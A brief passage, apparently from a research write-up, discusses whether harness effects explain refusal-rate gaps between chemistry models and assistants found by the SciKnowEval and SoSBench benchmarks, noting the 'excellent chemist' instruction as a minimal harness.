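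SciKnowEval and SoSBench tested each model without a harness, so this third cause can't explain the gaps they found between chemistry models and assistants. Instructions may still have shifted the refusal rates, since the "excellent chemist" instruction in SciKnowEval is itself a very small harness.
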